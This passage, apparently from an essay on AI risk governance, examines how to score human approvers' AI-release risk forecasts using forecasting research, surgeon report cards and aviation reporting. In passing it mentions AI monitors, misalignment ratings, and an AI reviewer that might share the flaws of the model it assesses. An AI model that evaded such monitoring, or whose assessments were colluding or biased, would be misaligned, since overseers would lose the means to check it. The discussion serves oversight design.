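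| 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.0260 | 0.149 |

For the approver who said 2 percent, each of the 49 harmless systems adds 0.02², or 0.0004, and the harmful one adds 0.98², or 0.9604. The total is 0.98, and dividing by 50 gives 0.0196.

The approver who said 2 percent got the frequency exactly right, while the one who said 0 percent called harm impossible fifty times and was wrong once. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.0004, because stating *q* when the true probability is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the score on average. Saying 10 percent adds 16 times as much as saying 0 percent. A company would usually want the 0 percent forecast to be penalized more, because a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary safeguard.

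Under the logarithmic score, a single harm after a forecast of 0 percent gives an infinite penalty that later successes cannot offset. A company that used this score would have to set a lowest allowed probability, such as 0.01 percent. It would also still have to wait for a harm to identify an overconfident approver. If each release carries a 2 percent risk, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the 50 releases causes harm, and the approver who said 0 percent then gets a perfect score under both formulas.

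The approver who always said 2 percent scored well without telling the company which releases to worry about. An approver who instead gave 20 percent to five releases, including the harmful one, and 0.5 percent to the other 45 would have a Brier score of 0.0160 and a logarithmic score of 0.055, both better than any in the table. Researchers call the ability to separate harmful releases from harmless ones "discrimination", which is distinct from calibration.

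### A calibration table

To check calibration, someone groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with what happened. This invented table covers 500 risk calls.

| Stated probability | Calls | Harms expected | Harms observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 6 | 2% |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 6 | 5% |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 9 | 15% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 7 | 35% |

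The approvers expected 31 harms and 28 occurred, so overall they look slightly too cautious. But harm was twice as common as they claimed among the systems they considered safest, which are the most likely to ship without extra safeguards. This could be bad luck, since six or more harms would occur in that group about 8 percent of the time if the true risk were 1 percent.

Researchers often summarize such a table by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each row, then averaging over all the forecasts. Here the 20 forecasts at 50 percent account for 71 percent of the result, and the 300 forecasts at 1 percent account for 5 percent. A company that cares mostly about its low-risk forecasts should therefore look at the 1 percent row separately.

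### Forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies seldom keep a record like this. Their analysts rarely state numbers, nobody routinely tracks whether the forecasts came true, and some people may worry about what the scores would reveal. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied an exception. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government attached numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. They chose from nine values, ranging from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, which appeared only in internal versions of the reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

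Two experts from outside the division judged whether the events had happened. They agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both checked. Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 usable forecasts, of which 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The average Brier score was 0.074.

The analysts showed far more skill than the approver who said 2 percent every time, even though the approver's score of 0.0196 looks better. Someone who gave the base rate as the probability of every event in the Canadian study would have scored 0.240. This implies that the events happened about 40 or about 60 percent of the time, and such events are much harder to score well on than rare harms. To judge a raw Brier score, a company therefore needs to know what someone would have scored by always giving the base rate.

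The analysts' forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political forecasters in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because they had to defend their forecasts to skeptical readers.

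Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of this afterwards by moving each forecast to a more extreme value on the same scale, so that, for example, 75 percent became 90, 25 became 10, and 10 became 0. The typical gap between stated and observed frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warned other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Copying it would be especially unwise for risk calls, because changing 10 percent to 0 turns a warning into a claim that harm is impossible. The analysts' scale also had no values between 0 and 10 percent, where almost all low-risk calls would fall.

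The study left out about 16 percent of the forecasts because they used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. Treating these as 50 percent forecasts raised the Brier score only to 0.097. The study also left out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that the analysts had done well because their topics were easy.

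### Training, teams and fast feedback

The Good Judgment Project, a research team led from the University of Pennsylvania, competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 of its participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. They could update a forecast until the question closed. Skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so the scores reflected more than luck. Participants did better if they had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics, and were more open-minded.

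The project also improved forecasters' accuracy by training them in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to average estimates and watch for their own biases. Forecasters also did better when they worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Teams performed about 10 percent better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

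The project put the top 2 percent of its first-year forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, into elite teams. It called this tracking, and their accuracy improved further. The improvement could have several causes, since the elite forecasters had better teammates and perhaps more motivation. The training would be easiest for an AI company to copy, because the company wouldn't need to know who its best approvers are.

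Weather forecasters have the most favorable conditions for learning. Mandel and Barnes list them, along with bridge players, as very well calibrated experts. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day sees 365 outcomes a year, each within about a day. If it rains one day in five, about 73 of those outcomes are rain. An approver who makes 50 decisions a year, each with a 2 percent risk of harm within twelve months, will see about one harm from each year's decisions and may wait a year for it.

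Weather forecasters can't change the weather, and Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence analysts don't intervene in the events they forecast either. They contrast analysts with physicians, who may be overconfident but have little reason to question a forecast if the patient recovers. An approver who demands a safeguard is more like the physician, because the safeguard may be the reason no harm follows.

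### Putting numbers on words

In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a historian and senior figure in the office that wrote the warning, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. A State Department official told Kent that he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

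Kent described this misunderstanding in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases, such as about 75 percent for "probable" and about 93 percent for "almost certain". Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, and he called them poets. A similar misunderstanding had affected the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military planners who put the chance of success at about 30 percent told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and Kennedy took this as encouragement.

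The US intelligence community's current standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns a probability range to each phrase. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20, and the lowest phrases, "remote" and "almost no chance", mean 1 to 5. A reviewer can then score a forecast of "likely" by using the middle of its range. The Canadian follow-up study translated words into numbers in a similar way.

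"Low" in an AI company's risk report has no such range, so it can't be scored. In the example of 50 calls, an approver who wrote "low" every time would have a logarithmic score of 0.098 if the word meant 2 percent and 0.149 if it meant 10 percent. The company could adopt a list of phrases, but the intelligence community's list would be too coarse because it has nothing below 1 percent. The company would need separate words for risks of about one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

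Asking reviewers to work out afterwards what the approver meant would be a poor substitute. *Too soon to tell* discusses a comparison of an internal US prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports. People had to infer probabilities from the reports' wording, and their inferences correlated strongly with their own forecasts. A reviewer who translated the word "low" in an old judgment into a number could likewise end up scoring their own opinion instead of the approver's.

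### Whether skill carries over to rare, severe events

The most direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers in 2022. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to human survival by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. Participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the long-term risks were.

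Good and bad short-term forecasters held much the same range of views about catastrophic risk, so a company couldn't settle a disagreement about that risk by asking who had the better short-term record. Nobody can yet tell whether short-term skill carries over to forecasts about 2100, because the outcomes aren't known.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Many of an approver's judgments would also be about such events, so someone who always stated the base rate would be hard to outscore.

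People may also err differently on rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. An approver with this bias would be too cautious, and a scoring system might never detect the bias.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, which can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. One always reports it. The other does too, except when it is below 1 percent, and then reports 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the first would score better, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

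Those numbers are so large because the two people forecast different events, most of which aren't rare, and luck on the common events outweighs the small difference on the rare ones. If both forecast the same events, and every event had a true probability below 1 percent, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 1,000 to 1,500 forecasts under either formula. That is still a lot, but a company could get closer to it by having all its approvers answer the same large set of narrow questions.

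### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to using probabilities of human extinction from AI to justify public policy. They argue that forecasters cannot defend these probabilities with past cases, a theory, or a good track record. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency. There is no comparable theory of how people might lose control of an AI system. A good record of forecasting elections is weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction from AI, because the two questions are so different.

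They also point out that the estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages inflated estimates, because an unsure forecaster will choose a high number to avoid an enormous penalty. This is partly right, but some of the increase is justified. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000. The average is about one in 200, which is fifty times the lower figure and is the correct number for weighing costs against benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards people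 for reporting the average, though they think the median might better match what people mean by their true belief.

A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They reply to a related point by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a political claim, and it won't persuade someone who thinks the burden belongs to the companies creating the risk.

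Their argument applies only weakly to an approver's ordinary risk calls. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies, and that people can demonstrate skill at predicting AI milestones such as benchmark scores. An approver has many past cases to learn from when predicting whether anyone will bypass a model's filters within three months, but almost none when predicting whether the model will contribute to thousands of deaths. A company shouldn't treat a good record on the first kind of prediction as proof of good judgment on the second.

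### Questions that resolve too late

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes ways to score people on such questions without waiting decades. In reciprocal scoring, an organizer randomly assigns accurate forecasters to two separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median answer. If team A predicts 3 percent and team B's median is 4 percent, team A gets its score within days.

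The method depends on each team expecting the other to try hard to find the truth, because then the best way to predict the other team is to work out the true answer. Earlier research by Karger and colleagues found that people predicting each other were often as accurate as people predicting reality. But both teams can share a misconception. Narayanan and Kapoor add that after a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters can stay close to those numbers. A company's approvers would probably find it even easier to predict each other without working out the true answer, because they already know what their colleagues think.

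Answers that depend on other people's opinions can also confuse readers of the results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a monthly survey of AI experts, revised its first report after a critic identified an error in how it had framed a question of this kind, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Karger and colleagues' other main proposal is to look for early events that should change forecasts of a distant one, and to arrange them in a conditional tree. In their example, the first question is whether AI will score above 70 percent on a software engineering test by 2030. If it does, forecasters give a 45 percent chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15 percent a year by 2045. If it doesn't, they give a 10 percent chance. In a useless tree, the first question is whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the chance of that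 growth is 15 percent either way.

To compare possible early questions, they divide the gap between the two average forecasts by how much forecasters disagree within each branch:

Evidence ratio ≈ difference between the two average forecasts ÷ average standard deviation within the branches

If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points in each branch, the ratio would be 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5 for the software question and 0 for the baseball question.

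An AI company could use this to choose what its approvers forecast. Suppose its experts put the risk of a model helping with a major cyberattack at 2 percent if outside testers defeat its safeguards within 90 days, and at 0.2 percent if they don't. If the standard deviation is half a percentage point in each case, the ratio is 3.6. The approver could forecast the result of the 90-day test and be scored that same quarter. The score would measure how well the approver understood the safeguards, but the link from broken safeguards to a major attack would still be a matter of opinion.

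The proposal also includes practice in simulated worlds, where people can learn to tell very small probabilities apart. This would suit approvers because a simulation can run thousands of times, producing enough rare disasters to check whether events someone rates at one in 1,000 happen about that often.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, they gave low probabilities to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high school students.

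| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four surprises aren't independent, because they all came from the same rapid progress in language models. The forecasters also overestimated some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

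Experts and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy across all 38 resolved questions. An overall score would have hidden that superforecasters gave the AI results less than half the probability that experts did. A company that scores its approvers should keep a separate score for each field, such as biology or cybersecurity, even though each score will then be based on fewer judgments.

Experts haven't always predicted AI progress better than other forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021. Forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in the first contest and again in the follow-up for 2023, in which experts underestimated it even more. In another survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, experts thought it would be years before AI could write a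 high school history essay.

Experts have since moved their longer-term forecasts earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. Neither date can be scored yet, and the change could be a sensible response to progress or could continue an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away.

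Newer forecasts have had the same problem. In April and May 2026, the expert panel estimated the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

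An approver who underestimates what a model can do, or what it will be able to do with better tools in six months, will tend to rate its risk too low, which is the dangerous direction to err in a low-risk call. But benchmark scores don't measure harm, and someone could underestimate AI's abilities while overestimating how much damage people would do with them.

The panel has also forecast harm itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event does happen, the median expert gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 percent chance of an event by 2031. An approver could use a figure like this as a rough base rate for the whole industry and then ask how much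 of it one release contributes.

The same survey shows why the wording of a question matters. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Since the question specified the initial release, even someone who thought the forecast had come true in spirit could see why.

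### AI as a second forecaster

AI systems can now forecast well enough to give a second opinion on many ordinary questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's scores since the comparisons began.

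| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are small enough that they could be luck. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 percent range of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, based on 99 questions that both teams answered. The professionals did better on 64 percent of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

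Adding more bots to a team doesn't always improve its forecasts. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A company that wants an AI second opinion should therefore test which systems forecast well and combine a few of those.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from another benchmark. In October 2025, the best AI model on ForecastBench still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

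Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of ForecastBench's questions are easy to answer from sports or climate records, and that the AI systems may be copying prediction markets. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the matter, but a separate analysis, *The copier line*, gives some support to the claim about copying. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark that it compares with the market prices they were shown, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it.

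An AI forecaster would have no market price to copy when answering an approver's questions. Those questions concern private test results and safeguards, and are mostly about rare events, whereas Metaculus questions are typically about things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that AI could help with short-term questions, such as whether testers will defeat a safeguard within 90 days, but weak evidence that it can judge the chance of a catastrophe. As with Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report, the AI forecaster might also share the flaws of the model it is assessing.

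Even so, a second forecast from an AI system would take little effort to get. The company could give the system the same file as the approver, record its probability before the approver sees it, and score both forecasts when the question resolves. If the two forecasts differed widely, the file would deserve another look before the outcome is known.

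## Whether to score the person, the team or the method

A volunteer in a forecasting tournament loses little by scoring badly, but an approver might lose a promotion or a job. Some approvers would protect their scores by reading the evidence more carefully, and others by avoiding decisions that could go wrong. New York has published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients since the early 1990s, and the surgeons seem to have both taken more care and avoided risky operations.

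### Why a score might need a name

When a committee gets a single score, each member can blame the others for it. Scoring each person by name makes it clear who is responsible for a rating and lets that person see which of their judgments to review.

Named scores could also help a company decide whose opinion to trust. Without them, the most senior or most stubborn person may win a dispute like the one inside Anthropic over its August misalignment rating. Scores could let the company give more weight to people who had been right more often on similar questions.

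Past results predict later ones in heart surgery. Ashish Jha of Harvard studied New York's public data from 31 hospitals between 1989 and 2002. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*, he found that patients could greatly reduce their chance of dying by choosing a top performer, though there was no real evidence that they used the ratings. Surgeons with poor results were more likely to change profession, which helps patients if those surgeons were bad at their jobs but harms them if the surgeons were unlucky or had taken on the hardest cases.

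### What a name can hide

Even hundreds of operations a year can be too few to compare heart surgeons fairly. When Britain's society of heart surgeons reported on individual surgeons in 2003, it thought it inappropriate to give exact death rates. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate* explains that the society stated only whether each surgeon met its standard, which was to be within 99.99 percent confidence limits around the national average. If the national death rate were 2 percent, a surgeon with 200 operations would expect four deaths and would need about 15 to fall outside those limits. Surgeons would very rarely fail through bad luck alone, but one whose patients died at three times the average rate would usually pass. An approver who makes 50 calls a year would be even harder to judge.

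Approvers also share their decisions with other people. At Anthropic, staff experts draft every Risk Report and the same two executives sign it. Scoring either executive would be much the same as scoring the whole company, and wouldn't separate the executive's judgment from the quality of the draft. A drafter's score might reflect a rating that the drafter had argued against.

Individual scores also depend on how difficult the cases are. An approver who handles minor updates will make fewer mistakes than an equally good one who handles new models with new abilities. If both know that someone is counting their mistakes, the second has a reason to pass difficult files to a colleague or rate everything high.

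### New York's surgeon report cards

New York began collecting death rates for coronary bypass surgery in 1989. It published them for hospitals from December 1990 and for individual surgeons from 1992, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Edward Hannan and colleagues in which the adjusted death rate fell 41 percent, from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Good, average and poor performers all improved. But most of that period came before the state published individual surgeons' rates, so naming surgeons can't explain much of the fall.

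Deaths also fell in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of results. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues) found that the state's adjusted death rate fell by 42 percent between 1990 and 1994. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) provides better evidence for New York by comparing the state with the whole country. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33 percent among elderly patients in New York and by 19 percent nationally. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to get a bypass, and fewer residents left the state for one, so surgeons did not seem to be turning patients away.

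*Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues, 2003) covers a later period, 1994 to 1999. The adjusted odds of death were 34 percent lower in New York, and 21 percent lower in Pennsylvania, than in parts of the country without such programs. Neither gap grew during those years. Both states may have improved early in their programs and kept the gain, or they may have had lower death rates before the programs began. The odds of death fell significantly in New Jersey, the only region to start its program during the study period. This is stronger evidence that the programs reduce deaths, but it comes from only one state.

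These death rates count only patients who had surgery, so a surgeon can lower them by operating on healthier people. Suppose 800 fairly healthy patients each have a 1 percent chance of dying after surgery. Another 200 are very ill, and each has a 10 percent chance of dying with surgery and 20 percent without it.

| | Deaths after surgery | Published death rate | Deaths among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
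| Surgeons operate on everyone | 28 | 2.8% | 28 |
| Surgeons refuse the very ill | 8 | 1.0% | 48 |

Refusing the very ill cuts the published rate by almost two-thirds, but 20 more people die. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are is supposed to prevent this, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that are not in the state's database.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect in *Is More Information Better?* by also following elderly patients who had gone to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in this group. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 through 1994, and measured how ill patients had been by their hospital costs and days in hospital in the previous year.

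After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. More heart attack patients got a bypass, as Peterson and colleagues had found for New York, but the whole increase was among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent. The evidence on deaths was weaker, as deaths among these sicker patients rose significantly in only one version of the analysis. The report cards also did some good, because teaching hospitals began to treat more of the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. Their data covered at most the first four years of each program.

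Among only the patients who had surgery, the group the earlier studies had looked at, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. Both sets of findings could therefore be correct measurements that differ mostly in which patients they count. An AI company that scored its approvers would need to count every system submitted for approval, including those an approver delayed, passed on or rated high.

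In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. In another, described by Leivaditis and colleagues, 66 percent of New York's heart surgeons were less willing to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state did not publish results for torn aorta operations.

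Doctors seem to have become less reluctant to treat patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, because the published figures left those patients out. A company could likewise exempt its hardest risk judgments from individual scores, but those are the judgments it most needs to get right.

Scoring a person rather than a team also changes the incentive. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, points out that a hospital can improve its score by giving each patient to the most suitable surgeon. A surgeon with a personal score may do better by refusing the patient. A team score might similarly encourage approvers to send a difficult biology file to the colleague who knows the most biology.

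### Asking how people decided

A company can hold approvers responsible for being right, which psychologists call outcome accountability, or for reaching their judgments carefully, which they call process accountability. Process accountability has done better in most laboratory experiments.

In a 1996 study, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates told some people to expect an interview about how they had made their judgments (process accountability) and offered others money for accurate ones (outcome accountability). The people expecting an interview gave better-calibrated probabilities, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). One explanation is that having to explain their judgments leads people to look at more of the evidence, while having to be right adds stress without showing them how to improve.

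Process accountability doesn't always have this advantage. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required seeing how many features fit together. Judging an AI system's overall risk may well be closer to the second kind. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit from process accountability.

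Patil and colleagues also doubt that the experiments resemble real organizations. In the laboratory, people held to account for their process usually didn't know what their questioners considered a good process, so they had to think of every objection. Employees generally know what their managers want to see. An approver who knows that reviewers look for a table of test results and a paragraph on uncertainty can supply both without thinking any harder, and Anthropic's yearly compliance check has the same weakness.

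The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways that had little to do with accountability. People in the process groups got an interview with someone interested in their reasoning, while many in the outcome groups got only a bonus payment. Small changes in wording can also matter, such as whether the experimenter asks or requires people to explain a conclusion. A company that wants honest answers from its approvers should probably ask for explanations rather than require them.

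Many of the forecasters in the previous section did very well under outcome accountability, but most had quick feedback and no career at stake. When harms are slow and rare, a company gets more from asking how the approver reached the rating than from judging the outcome. It should still check some short-term outcomes, because otherwise it can't tell careful reasoning from a well-written file.

### What US aviation protects

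People also have to report mistakes before anyone can learn from them. In US aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics or anyone else can report a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the program to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash that revealed how little information people in aviation shared. NASA runs the program, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the agency that punishes pilots. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns.

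A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report to discipline anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Separately, the FAA waives the penalty for some violations it discovers by other means, if the person reported them in time. NASA lists the conditions, which are summarized below.

| What the pilot reports | What happens |
|---|---|
| An accidental violation, such as flying at the wrong altitude | The FAA can't use the report. If it learns of the violation elsewhere, it can record it but will not fine the pilot or suspend the license |
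| The same, but the FAA found another violation in the past five years | The FAA can't use the report, but it can penalize the pilot on other evidence |
| A deliberate violation, or one that shows a lack of competence | As above, unless the violation was a crime |
| An accident or a crime | No protection. NASA passes on the report with the name attached |

Shackelford's *FAA updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's note, stresses that the waiver removes only the penalty. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules. A NASA presentation (2021) quotes the FAA as being lenient because filing a report indicates "a constructive attitude".

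An AI company could protect an approver or tester who promptly reports that a signed risk file contains a false claim. The company would still correct the rating and record the error, but it wouldn't use the report to punish the person. The protection wouldn't cover someone who had knowingly signed a false claim. If the engineer in the invented coding assistant example had forgotten to connect the monitor, this rule would have given them a reason to speak up before a customer lost data.

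The reports would be much harder to anonymize than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps only one team at a company ran a particular test, so readers would know who filed the report. Protection would depend on the employer keeping its promise. The reports also couldn't be used to calculate an error rate, for the same reason that radiologists' voluntary submissions can't. If managers counted reports against the people who filed them, people would probably stop filing them.

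### When the scorer is also the employer

New York State scored surgeons but didn't employ most of them or profit from their operations. An AI company would score its own staff on decisions that affect its revenue. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that AI teams have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a higher rating may delay a release or require more spending on safeguards.

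Individual scores might offset some of the pressure to release, because an approver whose record shows only missed dangers will want to rate more systems high. There is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance, though, and the company controls the one that comes from scoring, since it can decide who does the scoring, what counts as an error and whether a bad score affects anyone's pay. A member of OpenAI's advisory group who was often right to oppose releases might have an excellent score and still lose the seat, because the chief executive appoints the group.

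Scoring also needs people who will openly disagree with the approver and with the company's account of its own record. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagreed about whether people there could still do so safely. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

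The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

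Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rules it thinks they broke. Companies need to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, staff who watched this happen may now be less willing to talk to an outside reviewer, because they don't know exactly what they are allowed to share. A company that wanted outsiders to re-review its risk judgments could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what staff may show reviewers, and by letting someone other than the approvers' managers decide whether a disclosure broke the rule.

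### One record, scored three ways

Suppose three approvers, Adams, Brook and Cole, each make 40 low-risk classifications. Reviewers later re-rate all 120 and find 11 wrong. Someone else had sorted the files into routine and hard before the approvers saw them.

| Approver | Routine calls (wrong) | Hard calls (wrong) | Share wrong | Errors expected from this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 36 (1) | 4 (1) | 5% | 1.8 |
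| Brook | 30 (1) | 10 (2) | 7.5% | 2.8 |
| Cole | 10 (0) | 30 (6) | 15% | 6.4 |
| Total | 76 (2) | 44 (9) | 9.2% | 11 |

The last column applies the overall error rates, 2.6 percent for routine calls and 20.5 percent for hard ones, to each approver's own mix of cases.

Named scores would show everyone in the company that Cole was wrong three times as often as Adams, even though Cole made slightly fewer errors than expected and Adams slightly more. If all the files had been equally hard and the two approvers equally good, there would still have been about a 13 percent chance of Cole doing at least this much worse than Adams. Cole could also get a perfect score next year by rating every hard case high. If next year's cases were like this year's, that would prevent six errors and put unnecessary safeguards on 24 systems. Scoring probabilities instead of labels would make this less attractive,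 but Cole could still ask Adams to take the hard files.

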